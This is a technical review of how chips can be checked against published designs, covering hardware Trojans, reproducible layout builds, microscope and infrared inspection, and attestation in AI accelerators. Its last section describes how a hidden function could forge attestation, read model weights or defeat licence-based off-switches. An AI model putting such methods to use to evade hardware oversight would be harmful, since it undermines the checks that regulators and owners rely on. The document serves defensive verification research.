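RTL can mark some results "don't care", which lets the synthesis program choose whichever value saves gates. A malicious tool can use that choice to add a function, and a checker set to accept any value will pass it. Basu and colleagues reply that professional designers avoid such code and that automatic style checkers can find it. But a tiny open processor discussed on the Yosys forum, in *Gate Count Instability from Functionally Equivalent RTL*, uses a don't-care value in the code that selects a register's next value. An open project could ban don't-care values.

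Test circuitry makes the netlist do things that the RTL doesn't. Engineers usually handle this by telling the equivalence checker to assume that test mode is off. Someone still has to show that software can't turn test mode on in the finished chip, because otherwise a Trojan could use it as a trigger.

Memories usually come as ready-drawn blocks, and the checker doesn't look inside them. It confirms that the right wires connect to each block, but not that a memory returns what the processor stored. Analogue blocks, such as clock generators and voltage regulators, work with continuous voltages, so the checker can't verify them by comparing ones and zeros. Engineers have to check both kinds of block separately, using simulation or the supplier's drawings.

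The biggest obstacle for outsiders is getting the files. Flashbots' *ZTEE* explains that companies often license memory controllers and clock designs under terms that forbid publication. Foundries also keep their process design kits, including the cell libraries, secret, and their confidentiality agreements cover any layout made with the kits. Even if a company publishes its RTL and runs every check properly, the public has to take its word for the results. According to Flashbots, making the same chip on an open 130-nanometre process instead of a 28-nanometre one can cost 20 times as much.

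### Can two people build the same layout?

The Reproducible Builds project calls a build reproducible if "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies" from the same source code, build environment and instructions (quoted in the blog post *nixos is not reproducible*). If unrelated people build a file on separate machines and get identical copies, it's unlikely that someone tampered with one of the machines. Software developers have made good progress on reproducibility, and Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) cite high levels of it among Debian's packages.

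For a chip, an identical rebuild would also detect changes that equivalence checking misses. Basu and colleagues removed 38 pairs of power connections from the layout of an Arm Cortex-M0 processor, which lowered the voltage in parts of the chip and could make it fail. The logic was unchanged, so an equivalence checker would have passed the altered layout. Someone who rebuilt the layout with a clean tool would have found the difference.

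Open design flows are partly reproducible. Gaber, Farid and colleagues report in *OpenLane 2* that results on the same operating system "tend to be reproducible", and that synthesis gives the same result on x86 and ARM computers. Each step in OpenLane 2 gets a fixed set of inputs and may not modify them. The flow uses Nix to install exact versions of the tools. The developers of its successor, LibreLane, promise the same result from the same tools, flow and configuration. However, Nix alone doesn't guarantee identical output, because a program can still record the time or do its work in a varying order. GDSII, the usual file format for layouts, has fields for the date.

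In *Non-determinism with OpenROAD*, another thread on the Yosys forum, a user reports that synthesis of the open processor Microwatt gave two different results on the same machine with the same input. A colleague had seen the problem on a version of VeeR. By March 2026, developers believed the cause was that the program went through parts of the design in the order of their memory addresses, which can change from run to run. Sorting the parts first made the problem disappear, but one developer objected that this would hide the fault instead of fixing it.

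Small differences spread because ABC, the optimizer that Yosys uses, is very sensitive to its input. *Gate Count Instability from Functionally Equivalent RTL* explains that adding a comment or a blank line, or switching to another operating system, can change the netlist. The processor in that thread gained or lost 100–200 gates when its designer rewrote the RTL in equivalent ways. The Trojan that Moschos and Keromytis built has 144 gates, so an unexplained difference of that size could easily be mistaken for noise.

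Engineers at the Belgian research centre imec want chip-design flows to produce bit-exact results. Kourzanov and Anmol (2026), in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, used Guix, a system similar to Nix, to package CVA6 with the official RISC-V tests and four other simulators and emulators, so anyone can repeat the tests with exactly the same tools. They left synthesis and layout for later, so their work makes tests of the RTL repeatable, but not the steps that turn it into a chip layout. There appears to be no published case of unrelated parties rebuilding the final layout of a manufactured processor bit for bit.

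Closed files limit how many chips could benefit. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) argues that a fully open design would let third parties verify every step without trusting anyone. The main obstacles it names are the lack of open process kits for advanced chips and the difficulty of designing open versions of the circuits that send signals between chips.

### Signed build records and parts lists

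A signed build record lists the inputs and tools used to produce a file. The best-known rules for such records are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first build level requires the producer to supply a record of how it made the file. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third requires the service to keep its signing key away from the build scripts, so that a tampered script can't forge a record. SLSA is meant for software, but a chip project could use similar records to list the hashes of its RTL, tools, cell library, scripts and layout.

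Such a record would expose someone who swapped the layout after the build, or an engineer who used a script that isn't in the public repository. The XZ Utils attacker relied on a similar difference between the release and the repository. But a record can be complete and correct and still describe a tampered chip. If an attacker alters a cell library in March and a company builds a layout with it in April, the record will have the altered library's correct hash and a valid signature. Like a signed commit, the record doesn't show that the file is safe, but once someone discovers the tampering, such records identify every other layout built with that library.

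A hardware bill of materials lists a product's components and their suppliers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for these lists in 2023, mainly to help buyers assess supply-chain risks. A bill that lists a whole processor as one item doesn't help find a hidden instruction. A more detailed one could list the cores, memories and licensed blocks inside the chip, with their versions. Buyers of the C910 could have learned from such a list that the chip had a vector unit missing from the published source. But the supplier writes the list, and naming a version of a core doesn't prove that the chip contains it.

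### What independent tools and builders add

Basu and colleagues recommend buying design tools from one company and checking tools from another, since two companies are unlikely to insert the same fault. This is good advice, but tools with different names may share code. An equivalence checker built on Yosys, for example, might read the RTL with the same code that Yosys uses for synthesis. If that code misreads the RTL, both tools will make the same mistake and the check will pass.

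When an equivalence checker reports a difference, it also gives the inputs that cause it, so anyone can run them in a simulator to see which tool is right. A clean result is harder to confirm. The engineer can plant a small change in the real netlist, like the missing *b* in the example, and see whether the checker reports it. This catches a checker that always reports success, but not one that ignores a particular Trojan.

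Testers can detect Thompson's attack with a method that the security researcher David A. Wheeler calls diverse double-compiling. They build the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to build the same source again. The second binary should be identical to the suspect one if the build is reproducible and the suspect compiler is clean. If they differ, something is wrong with one of the compilers or with the build. The method doesn't carry over directly to synthesis, because two untampered synthesis programs produce different netlists from the same design, so engineers have to use equivalence checking instead.

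Using independent builders protects only against tampering in the parts they don't share. If three builders each have an independent 1% chance of running a compromised machine, the chance that all three machines are compromised is one in a million. But if all three download the same cell library, and there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with it, the chance that they all produce the same tampered layout is about 1%.

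Efforts to make builds identical can make developers depend on the same compiler. OpenROAD's *Testing local changes with Bazel* describes how the project has every developer build OpenROAD with exactly the same compiler, so that they all get the same program. If someone had tampered with that compiler, every copy would be affected in the same way, and comparing copies would not reveal the tampering. Kourzanov and Anmol chose Guix partly because it can build its compilers up from a starting program small enough for a person to check by hand. A foundry's cell library can't be built up this way, so builders have to accept it as supplied or inspect it cell by cell.

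## Can a finished chip be checked against the published design?

A finished chip can be partly checked against the published design. A laboratory can compare a chip with its layout almost gate by gate, but doing so destroys the chip. Methods that leave the chip working can rule out large additions, such as an extra block of memory, but would miss some of the smallest Trojans described in published research.

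### Why a chip has no hash

Huang begins the case against relying on open hardware by explaining how users can check software. Linux has more than 25 million lines of code, and few of its users have read any of them. They can still benefit from other people's reviews by using hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents, such as Git's version identifiers. If a user's copy has the same hash as the reviewed copy, the two are almost certainly identical. The computer can compare the hashes just before it runs the program.

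Experts can hash a processor's design files, but as Huang points out in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, nobody can hash the finished silicon. A factory worker, courier, customs official or warehouse worker could alter or swap a chip after the experts have finished their checks. The most thorough examinations also destroy the chip, so a buyer can't use a chip that has passed one. A tampered processor could also defeat hash checks on software, because it calculates the hashes itself and could report the expected answer for a malicious file.

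If Huang is right, a buyer's trust in a chip should depend mostly on how closely someone can examine it. An open design still helps, because the examiner needs something to compare the chip with. But the published design has to be the one the factory used, unlike openC910, which lacks the C910's vector unit.

### What someone at the foundry can change

The foundry receives the complete layout after all the reviews and proofs are finished. Most chip companies have no factory of their own, so their foundry is a separate company.

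In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) started with a finished 65-nanometre layout containing four encryption circuits and added a Trojan to each, using the procedure designers use for late corrections. The Trojans leak the encryption key through small changes in the chip's power consumption. The whole attack took a little over an hour and worked on every manufactured chip they tested.

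A2, which researchers at the University of Michigan presented in 2016, is an analogue Trojan. Its trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and the charge leaks away when the wire is quiet. The attacker runs a program that makes the wire switch unusually often. Once the capacitor is full enough, the circuit changes the stored bit that gives a program extra privileges. The team had an open processor, the OR1200, made with this Trojan inside, and the attack worked. Digital tests and proofs can't find A2 in the design files because someone adds it to the layout afterwards, and it counts events with a voltage instead of storage elements. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing extra wires around the sensitive ones to make tampering evident.

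Digital Trojans can also be added to a finished layout. In *Towards Practical Fabrication Stage Attacks Using Interrupt-Resilient Hardware Trojans* (2024), Moschos, Monrose and Keromytis designed Trojans that keep working even if the operating system switches to another program during the attack. They added these Trojans to the layout of a RISC-V processor that was ready for manufacture on a commercial 28-nanometre process.

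The additions delayed signals by an average of 20 picoseconds, or 2% of a clock cycle at one gigahertz. The layout still met the targets that designers check before manufacture, so a buyer who measured the chip's speed would be unlikely to notice anything.

Designers can make such attacks harder by leaving less free space in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a 7-nanometre process in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect their layouts from three attackers. It reports that even highly optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so the finished chip still needs to be inspected.

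### Comparing microscope images with the layout

The best public test of destructive inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023). It used four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and their layout files. Altering a finished chip is impractical, so a red team made small changes to the layout files instead. A blue team then had to find every difference between each chip and its file, which is the same task whether the chip or the file has been altered.

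The blue team removed material from the back of each chip, then photographed the chip with a scanning electron microscope. In these images, vias (tiny vertical connections) appear as bright spots on a dark background. Each type of standard cell has its own pattern of spots. A program looked up which type of cell the layout puts at each position and compared the image there with an example of that type.

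The team found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The program also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for a person to check by hand.

In 24 of the 40 changes, the red team replaced one cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues later searched the same images for these replacements using a different method. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, recorded only the positions of the vias, and flagged a cell if another type fitted it better than the type in the layout.

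| Process | Replaced cells | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The newer method found all 24, but it raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias. Since the two methods make different mistakes, Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

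Dorschel and colleagues ran their analysis on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their estimates add up to about five hours for the 90-nanometre chip and 26 for the 28-nanometre one, including two to four hours of human review. Most of the expense is in preparing and photographing the chip, which takes costly equipment and long hours of skilled work. A clean room would improve the results, because dirt on the chip can hide cells.

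Companies can already pay for similar work. *Patentstreit* (von Rekowski, 2026) describes a laboratory in Munich, part of the Fraunhofer research organisation, that exposes chips layer by layer and reconstructs their circuits to look for signs of patent infringement and manipulation. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) presents the service as a way for smaller companies to prove that someone has copied their chips.

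Images taken from the back of a chip show the cells but not most of the wiring above them. An attacker could connect spare gates by changing only the upper metal layers, which would leave every cell in place. Comparing the images with the published design would probably miss this change. Finding it would require exposing and photographing the metal layers too.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues asked what an attacker could do by choosing replacement cells that resemble the originals, which the red team had not tried to do. They scored every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions by the share of vias that line up. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical.

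The 28-nanometre library has five pairs of cells that score 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries have one each, and the 65-nanometre library has none, although its closest pair scores 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, while an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions".

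Dorschel and colleagues produced complete layouts of the Ibex core at 65 and 28 nanometres, then inserted a backdoor by swapping three cells in the first and two in the second. After the swaps, the circuit that checks whether a program has enough privilege always outputs yes. The attack adds no gates or wires. They never had these chips made, but they could judge what a microscope would show because Puschner and colleagues had already photographed nearly all the cells involved.

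The backdoor seems harder to see at 28 nanometres than at 65. When cells have identical via patterns, the detector can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Among the ten most similar pairs of cells on the 65-nanometre chip, it missed about half of the swaps for the worst two pairs and about a fifth or fewer for the others. Even if each of the three swaps independently had a 50% chance of escaping detection, all three would escape only one time in eight. But the examiner would have to pick out the real alarms from more than 5,000 false ones.

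This backdoor is always on, so an ordinary program can expose it by trying a forbidden operation and checking whether it succeeds. To hide the backdoor from such tests, the attacker would have to add a trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would require swapping many more cells. Each extra swap could be detected under the microscope, unless the attacker can build the whole trigger from pairs of cells that look identical.

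Sharper images of the same layer wouldn't distinguish cells whose patterns are identical. Removing layers from the front to expose the lowest metal might distinguish some pairs, but the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nanometres have their contacts in the same places in that layer too. The remaining difference may lie in the doping, the impurities that give each part of a transistor its electrical behaviour. Some microscopy techniques can show doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to get. The same techniques could help detect Trojans that change only the doping, which other researchers described in 2013.

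Designers can instead avoid cells that have a double, which adds much less overhead. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine affected cell types from their 28-nanometre design, the area grew by 0.013% and timing changed by 0.047%. An attacker at the foundry could still use the barred cells, but each one would look different from the cell it replaced. The overhead is so small that designers of any security-critical chip should probably do this, though they have to do it before manufacture.

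A chip can also match its layout and still contain a Trojan if someone has tampered with the layout's cells. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, put Trojans inside library cells, leaving the netlist unchanged. Ten altered cells enlarged an encryption circuit of 160,756 gates by 0.03%. Random tests, learned detectors and equivalence checking all missed them. Microscope images of the chip would match the layout because both contain the tampered cells. Someone has to check the drawings in the library, which is manageable because a library typically has only hundreds of cell types.

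### Seeing through the back of a chip

Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and longer. Huang (2023) uses this property in a method called IRIS, short for "infra-red, in situ". A lamp shines infrared light at the back of the chip, and a lightly modified digital camera photographs the circuits through the silicon. The chip can stay on its circuit board and still works afterwards. A commercial microscope that does this with a laser gives clearer images but costs roughly a million dollars.

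X-rays can produce far more detailed images without destroying the chip, but only at a handful of large physics laboratories. One such technique takes about three hours to image 20 cubic micrometres, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog. His automated infrared machine takes seconds per square millimetre and can photograph a whole chip in minutes. Huang proposes that a few people with such machines publish reference images, and that everyone else use a cheap camera to compare their own chips with those images.

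This method is fast, but its images lack fine detail because infrared light can't separate features much smaller than its wavelength. The images have a resolution of about a micrometre, which gives a reasonable chance of counting the gates on a chip made with a 130-nanometre process. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, and Huang estimates that the images can rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops. Polishing the back of the chip would improve the images, because the 22-nanometre chip he photographed had small ridges that scattered the light.

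That limit is close to the size of a real Trojan. A flip-flop takes up roughly as much room as five or six simple gates, so the 144 gates that Moschos and Keromytis added to CVA6 would take up about as much room as two dozen flip-flops. The Ibex backdoor would be invisible because it adds nothing. Infrared images also don't show doping, and they show little of the upper wiring.

Huang therefore wants to combine infrared images with scan chains. Chip designers connect a chip's storage elements into long chains so that a tester can load chosen bits, let the logic run and read out the results. This works well for finding manufacturing defects but poorly, by itself, for finding Trojans, because a malicious circuit can detect the test and give the right answers until it ends. However, the attacker needs extra gates to do this, for example for a clean copy of the altered logic, and the infrared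 images limit how many can be hidden.

The combination is promising, and it should also catch the Ibex backdoor, which gives wrong answers all the time. But Huang describes the method as probabilistic, and he hasn't yet found a formal way to calculate how much logic an attacker could hide from a given set of tests. The method also needs the manufacturer's help. Chipmakers normally keep their test patterns private, and they often permanently disable the scan chains before selling the chip, because someone could use them to read the chip's secrets.

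Outsiders can most easily check a chip that has an open layout and is made on an older process. Huang laid the design files for an open 130-nanometre chip over an infrared image of it, so that each cell in the file lines up with a spot in the picture. Basilisk is also made on a 130-nanometre process, so a similar comparison might work for it.

### Hidden memory in the Baochip-1x

The Baochip-1x is a useful test of infrared inspection on a newer process. Huang had it packaged so that people can photograph the silicon from behind, and bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) works out what can be proved about the chip's memory from these images.

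An attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory to store malicious code. A device designed for security clears or checks all its documented memory when it starts, but this would miss the added block. The attacker can keep the block switched off until software writes a secret sequence of words to a register, so scanning every address won't find it. A block of this size wouldn't make the chip noticeably larger, and its effect on power consumption would be smaller than the normal variation between chips.

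An infrared image of the chip reveals an added memory block. Even the smallest block is much larger than the finest detail in the image, because every block needs its own circuits for selecting addresses and reading data. Anyone can count the blocks and compare the number with the source code, and on the Baochip-1x the numbers match.

Huang can also see part of the structure inside each block. One memory in the data cache stores 1,024 words of 32 bits. Its image shows the 32 column circuits that read and write the bits, 16 on each side of a central strip. An attacker who made every word one bit longer would have to add another column circuit, which would be visible.

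The individual memory cells and rows are too small to see. Each row of this memory holds four words, so one extra row would add 16 bytes, enough for a copy of a 128-bit encryption key. An attacker who works on the netlist and has to use the foundry's standard memories couldn't easily add just one row. The address circuits are already full at 1,024 words, so a slightly larger memory would need an extra level of address circuits, which should show up in the image.

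Someone at the foundry who can redraw the memory is harder to rule out. Huang first calls detection "a coin toss", then says that infrared would definitely reveal the change on an older process and probably at 22 nanometres. The attacker would also need space for the logic that hides and uses the row. Huang concludes that inspection reduces the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. The block count supports this conclusion well, but the figure of a few dozen bytes depends on his judgement of how small a custom row could be.

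### What stays closed on the Baochip-1x

Infrared images can't replace source code that only the company can read. *Baochip-1x* lists the closed parts as the framework for the bus that carries data around the chip, the circuit that sends and receives USB signals, and analogue components such as the clock generator, voltage regulators and input and output pads.

Huang argues that these parts are effectively wires, since data should come out the same as it went in. This makes them easier to test than a processor, but he accepts that they could still contain a backdoor. The bus seems the most worrying, because one that altered values only after a secret sequence would pass ordinary tests and could still change what the core writes to memory.

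The chip also contains a proprietary ARM core. Crossbar was designing a security chip around that core, and Huang added his RISC-V cores in some of the unused space. The two companies can sell different products from the same masks by choosing which processor is active. On a Baochip-1x, the ARM core should be off. An infrared image can show that the core is present but not that it stays off, so a buyer has to rely on the circuit that disables it.

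### Measuring the chip while it runs

A Trojan's trigger has to monitor the chip even when its payload is inactive, which uses a little power. A tester can therefore run the same program on a suspect chip and on one known to be clean, and compare their power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. These side-channel measurements leave the chip intact and cost little compared with microscopy.

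Small variations in manufacturing make each chip draw a different amount of current, and Saravanan and colleagues note that these variations can mask a subtle Trojan. The CVA6 Trojan would be only one gate in 19,000 on a chip the size of Basilisk, so measuring the whole chip's power consumption is very unlikely to reveal it.

Measuring each part of the chip separately helps, because a Trojan then makes up a larger share of each measurement. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) uses a quantum diamond microscope, which maps the magnetic fields that a chip's currents produce. A machine-learning program then looks for unusual maps, without labelled examples of Trojans. The researchers tried this on FPGAs, where they could add and remove Trojans quickly, as a stand-in for chips altered at a foundry. They excluded analogue Trojans and changes to doping, so the results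 don't show whether the method would detect A2.

The tester also needs a clean chip for comparison, but confirming that a chip is clean is the problem the test was meant to solve. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same Trojan, so comparing the chips with each other won't reveal it. A laboratory could destructively inspect a few chips to show that the masks were clean, then measure other chips from the same batch as references.

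### Loading the processor after purchase

Huang's other answer is to use an FPGA instead of a fixed processor. The owner loads the processor's design onto the FPGA as a configuration file after the chip has left the factory, so the foundry doesn't know which part will hold, say, the privilege level. Huang also suggests placing the logic at random each time someone builds the file, so that an attacker who altered a few cells would be unlikely to hit the right ones. Altering enough cells to be sure of success would make the silicon noticeably larger, which X-rays could reveal without damaging the chip.

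This approach also makes it possible to check a hash again. Experts can review the processor's source code, build the configuration file and publish its hash, and users can check their own copies against it. The attacker may then tamper with the file instead, as Puschner and Becker did in 2024, but this is much easier to detect than tampering with silicon.

Users still have to trust the FPGA to some extent. The Xilinx model Huang chose has closed silicon and relied on the company's own design software, although volunteers were working on open tools and had documented much of the file format. Random placement also doesn't protect the fixed parts of the chip, such as the circuit that loads the configuration. FPGAs are expensive, and the price of Precursor, a working device Huang built around one, was a main reason for developing infrared inspection and moving to a dedicated chip.

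| Method | Finest detail | Cost | What it can exclude | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscope, from the back | Individual vias | Expensive equipment, long hours of skilled work and the chip itself | Nearly all added or replaced cells | Look-alike cells, changes to doping or upper wiring |
| Infrared imaging | About a micrometre | A modified camera, or roughly a million dollars for a laser microscope | Extra memory blocks or cores; at 22 nm, more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops | Swapped cells, small Trojans, changes to doping or upper wiring |
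| Side-channel measurements | The whole chip for power, or small areas for magnetic fields | Low for power measurements | Additions whose effect is larger than normal variation | Small Trojans, and any Trojan that the reference chip also has |
| FPGA | Every bit of the configuration file, but not the silicon | A more expensive device | A few altered cells aimed at a particular part of the processor | Changes to the FPGA's fixed circuits |

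### How many chips to inspect

A buyer who receives thousands of chips can't destroy them all, so an electron microscope can only check a sample. If a share $p$ of a large shipment has been altered and the buyer inspects $n$ chips at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered chip is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are altered and the buyer inspects 100 of them perfectly, the chance of missing the tampering is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the buyer would have to inspect and destroy 299 chips. Dorschel and colleagues' method takes about 21 hours to find the vias and search for Trojans in each 28-nanometre chip, so the analysis alone would take almost nine months on one laptop.

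If the inspection detects an altered chip only half the time, as Puschner and colleagues' method did with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, the chance of missing the tampering in 100 chips rises to about 61%.

How many chips are altered depends on the attack. Someone who changes the masks alters every chip the foundry makes with them, so inspecting one chip is enough if the method can detect the change. Someone who swaps a single chip on its way to a particular customer is much harder to catch. If one chip in a shipment of 10,000 is altered, inspecting 100 has a 1% chance of finding it. The buyer also has to choose the sample, because a dishonest supplier could send unaltered chips for inspection and altered ones for use.

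Infrared imaging doesn't have this sampling problem, because a buyer can photograph every chip and still use it. A buyer could sensibly combine the two methods by destroying a few random chips to check the masks in detail, and comparing infrared images of all the others with reference images from the same batch. This should expose an extra memory block or a different core even if only one chip in the shipment has it, but it would not expose a single chip with two swapped cells.

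## What follows for chips that run AI workloads?

NVIDIA's AI chips, the most widely used, contain RISC-V cores that the company designed in-house, so a buyer can learn little about them from reviews and proofs of open cores. Public designs matter more in security blocks, the small circuits that check a chip's firmware and report what the chip is running. A tampered security block is especially dangerous because it could report a tampered system as genuine. Security blocks are small enough to verify much more thoroughly than a whole AI chip.

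### Where open designs sit in AI hardware

Each NVIDIA chip typically has between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). These cores manage functions such as power, memory and security, while other circuits do most of the AI arithmetic. NVIDIA has added its own extensions to the RISC-V instruction set, and RISC-V International mentions no published source code for the cores.

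An AI accelerator also needs a host, an ordinary processor that runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerator. NVIDIA is adapting CUDA, its software for programming accelerators, to RISC-V hosts. RISC-V International's *NVIDIA on RVA23* (2025) reports that in August 2025 NVIDIA still lacked server-class RISC-V hardware to test this on. The host has to meet the RVA23 profile, but its maker doesn't have to publish the core's design.

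Some accelerator designs are public. NVIDIA has released the RTL of one version of its Deep Learning Accelerator, NVDLA, a much smaller design than the chips that train large models.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, the main open security block for data centres. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as designed to be built into processors, GPUs and other accelerators. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips, according to CHIPS Alliance. Its RTL and firmware are public. Its core is VeeR EL2, and Ecosyste.ms's copy of the project's page links to the core's test results. Anyone who signs the contributor agreement can propose a change, but the four founding companies settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

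OpenTitan's RTL is public too, including its Ibex core. A server maker could put an OpenTitan chip on the circuit board to check firmware before the rest of the machine starts.

Including an open security block such as Caliptra doesn't make the rest of a chip open. Caliptra's specification leaves out analogue circuits, defences in the physical layout and testing after manufacture, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). Each chipmaker has to handle these itself.

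### What a hidden function could reach

One of NVIDIA's RISC-V cores, the GPU system processor, has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. The GPU's memory holds an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The processor also runs a separation kernel, a small program that keeps different customers' work apart. A hidden instruction that raised the privilege level on this core could presumably bypass that separation, read the weights or change the results.

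This is an inference from the core's position, and nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack. The attacker would also need a way to reach the core. The host sends commands to the core, so a secret value in a command might work as a trigger, as a network packet did for King and colleagues' login backdoor.

A hidden function in the host would have less direct access. The host schedules the accelerator's work, so it could swap one program for another or copy data that passes through its own memory. Encryption between the customer and the accelerator would limit what the host could read, but the host could still block the work.

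In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined the block in NVDLA that receives requests to read or change the accelerator's settings. Each request has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for an address and two for the type of request. None shows whether the sender has permission. In simulation, the team sent 31 requests, and the block forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking privilege. The remaining request used an address that belongs to no part of the accelerator.

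This is a gap in the design, with no sign of a Trojan. It may be harmless, because a chipmaker can put the privilege check somewhere else. The team suggests that unauthorized control of the memory-transfer circuits could expose model weights, but didn't demonstrate this. The finding shows how hard it is to review one open block by itself. Someone could remove the privilege check from the surrounding chip without changing NVDLA's published source, so a reviewer of NVDLA would have no reason to object.

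| Position | Is the core or block public? | What a hidden function could reach | What researchers have demonstrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host processor | Depends on the vendor | Commands, and data in the host's memory | Privilege escalation on other processors |
| NVIDIA's GPU system processor | In-house design | Weights, results and the separation between customers | No attack, although NVIDIA confirms the access |
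| NVDLA's request block | Yes | Settings that control memory transfers | Missing privilege check, in simulation |
| Caliptra or OpenTitan | Yes | Firmware checks and attestation | Secure-boot bypass on Albartus and colleagues' research core |

### How a security block could falsify evidence

Attestation is a signed report of what a chip is running. With Caliptra, it works roughly like this:

1. Before the chip runs a piece of firmware, it calculates the firmware's hash and passes it to Caliptra.
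2. Caliptra adds the hash to a measurement register.
3. Someone who wants to check the chip, such as a customer, sends it a random number.
4. Caliptra signs the register's value and the random number with a key that belongs to that chip.
5. The customer verifies the signature and compares the register's value with the one that approved firmware would produce.

The random number prevents the chip from sending an old report. If $P$ is the register's value, $m$ is the new hash and $H$ is the hash function, the update is

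$$P_{\text{new}} = H(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $\|$ means joining two values together. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice, because each update depends on everything before it.

According to slides from the chip conference Hot Chips (2023), Caliptra's firmware can't read the keys and can only ask the hardware to sign. The firmware also can't choose which key the hardware uses or change the registers it signs. So even a hidden instruction with full control of the VeeR core shouldn't be able to copy the signing key.

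But an attacker may not need the key. Suppose the chip loads malicious firmware with hash $m_1$, and a hidden function replaces that hash with $m_0$, the hash of the approved firmware, just before step 2. The register then holds the value the customer expects. Caliptra signs it with the genuine key, and the customer's check passes. No one appears to have demonstrated this on Caliptra, but it follows from the update rule.

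The substitution can also happen outside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance requires the surrounding chip to measure the code it boots and send the resulting hash to Caliptra, so a Trojan in the surrounding chip could send the wrong hash. Even a perfect proof that Caliptra is correct wouldn't help against this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the more extreme possibility that the security block is a decoy with no real connection to the rest of the chip.

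False attestation is worse than most false reports because many other checks rely on attestation. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that Google uses features like these to confirm remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. A customer may release the key to an encrypted model only after the chip passes attestation. If the same block also signs the activity logs, comparing the logs with the attestation won't reveal the tampering, since the attacker controls both.

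A security block is small enough to make checking it manageable. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, while a large AI accelerator covers around 800, so a laboratory checking only Caliptra would have to photograph about 1/3,200 of the chip. It would also have to follow the wires that carry the measurements, to make sure the block is not a decoy. Ploix and colleagues' work covers most of the behaviour of Ibex, although OpenTitan may configure the core differently. None of the proofs described earlier covers VeeR EL2, the other core.

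### What AI agreements would require of hardware

Several proposals for governing AI would rely more heavily on security hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that accelerators include circuit blocks that check for a signed licence and stop the chip from working without one. A hidden function that made the check always pass would defeat the scheme, and one that made it always fail would let an attacker shut down somebody else's data centre. Both the regulator and the chip's owner therefore have reason to inspect the design.

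Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which rival states verify each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. The chip's designer, manufacturer and owner may all collude to deceive the other side. In one method, chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. These certificates depend on secure boot, the same check that Albartus and colleagues' microcode Trojan bypassed.

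Baker and colleagues conclude that the relevant hardware must meet four conditions for this to work. The state being checked has to disclose the design, or use a supplier that the other side trusts. Someone has to confirm that the real chips match the disclosed design, for example by taking apart a random sample. Experts then have to test the design for vulnerabilities, with mathematical proofs where possible. Finally, there has to be a way to respond to any vulnerability they find, such as revoking the chip's keys.

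The second requirement still needs research. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its RTL among the open problems. Rebuilding the layout from source is an alternative, but for a modern design the tools can need 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and they may produce a different layout each time. Taking chips apart is slow because an advanced chip has up to 100 layers. A laboratory that can spare enough chips could speed this up by destroying many copies at once, removing layers from each and stopping at a different one.

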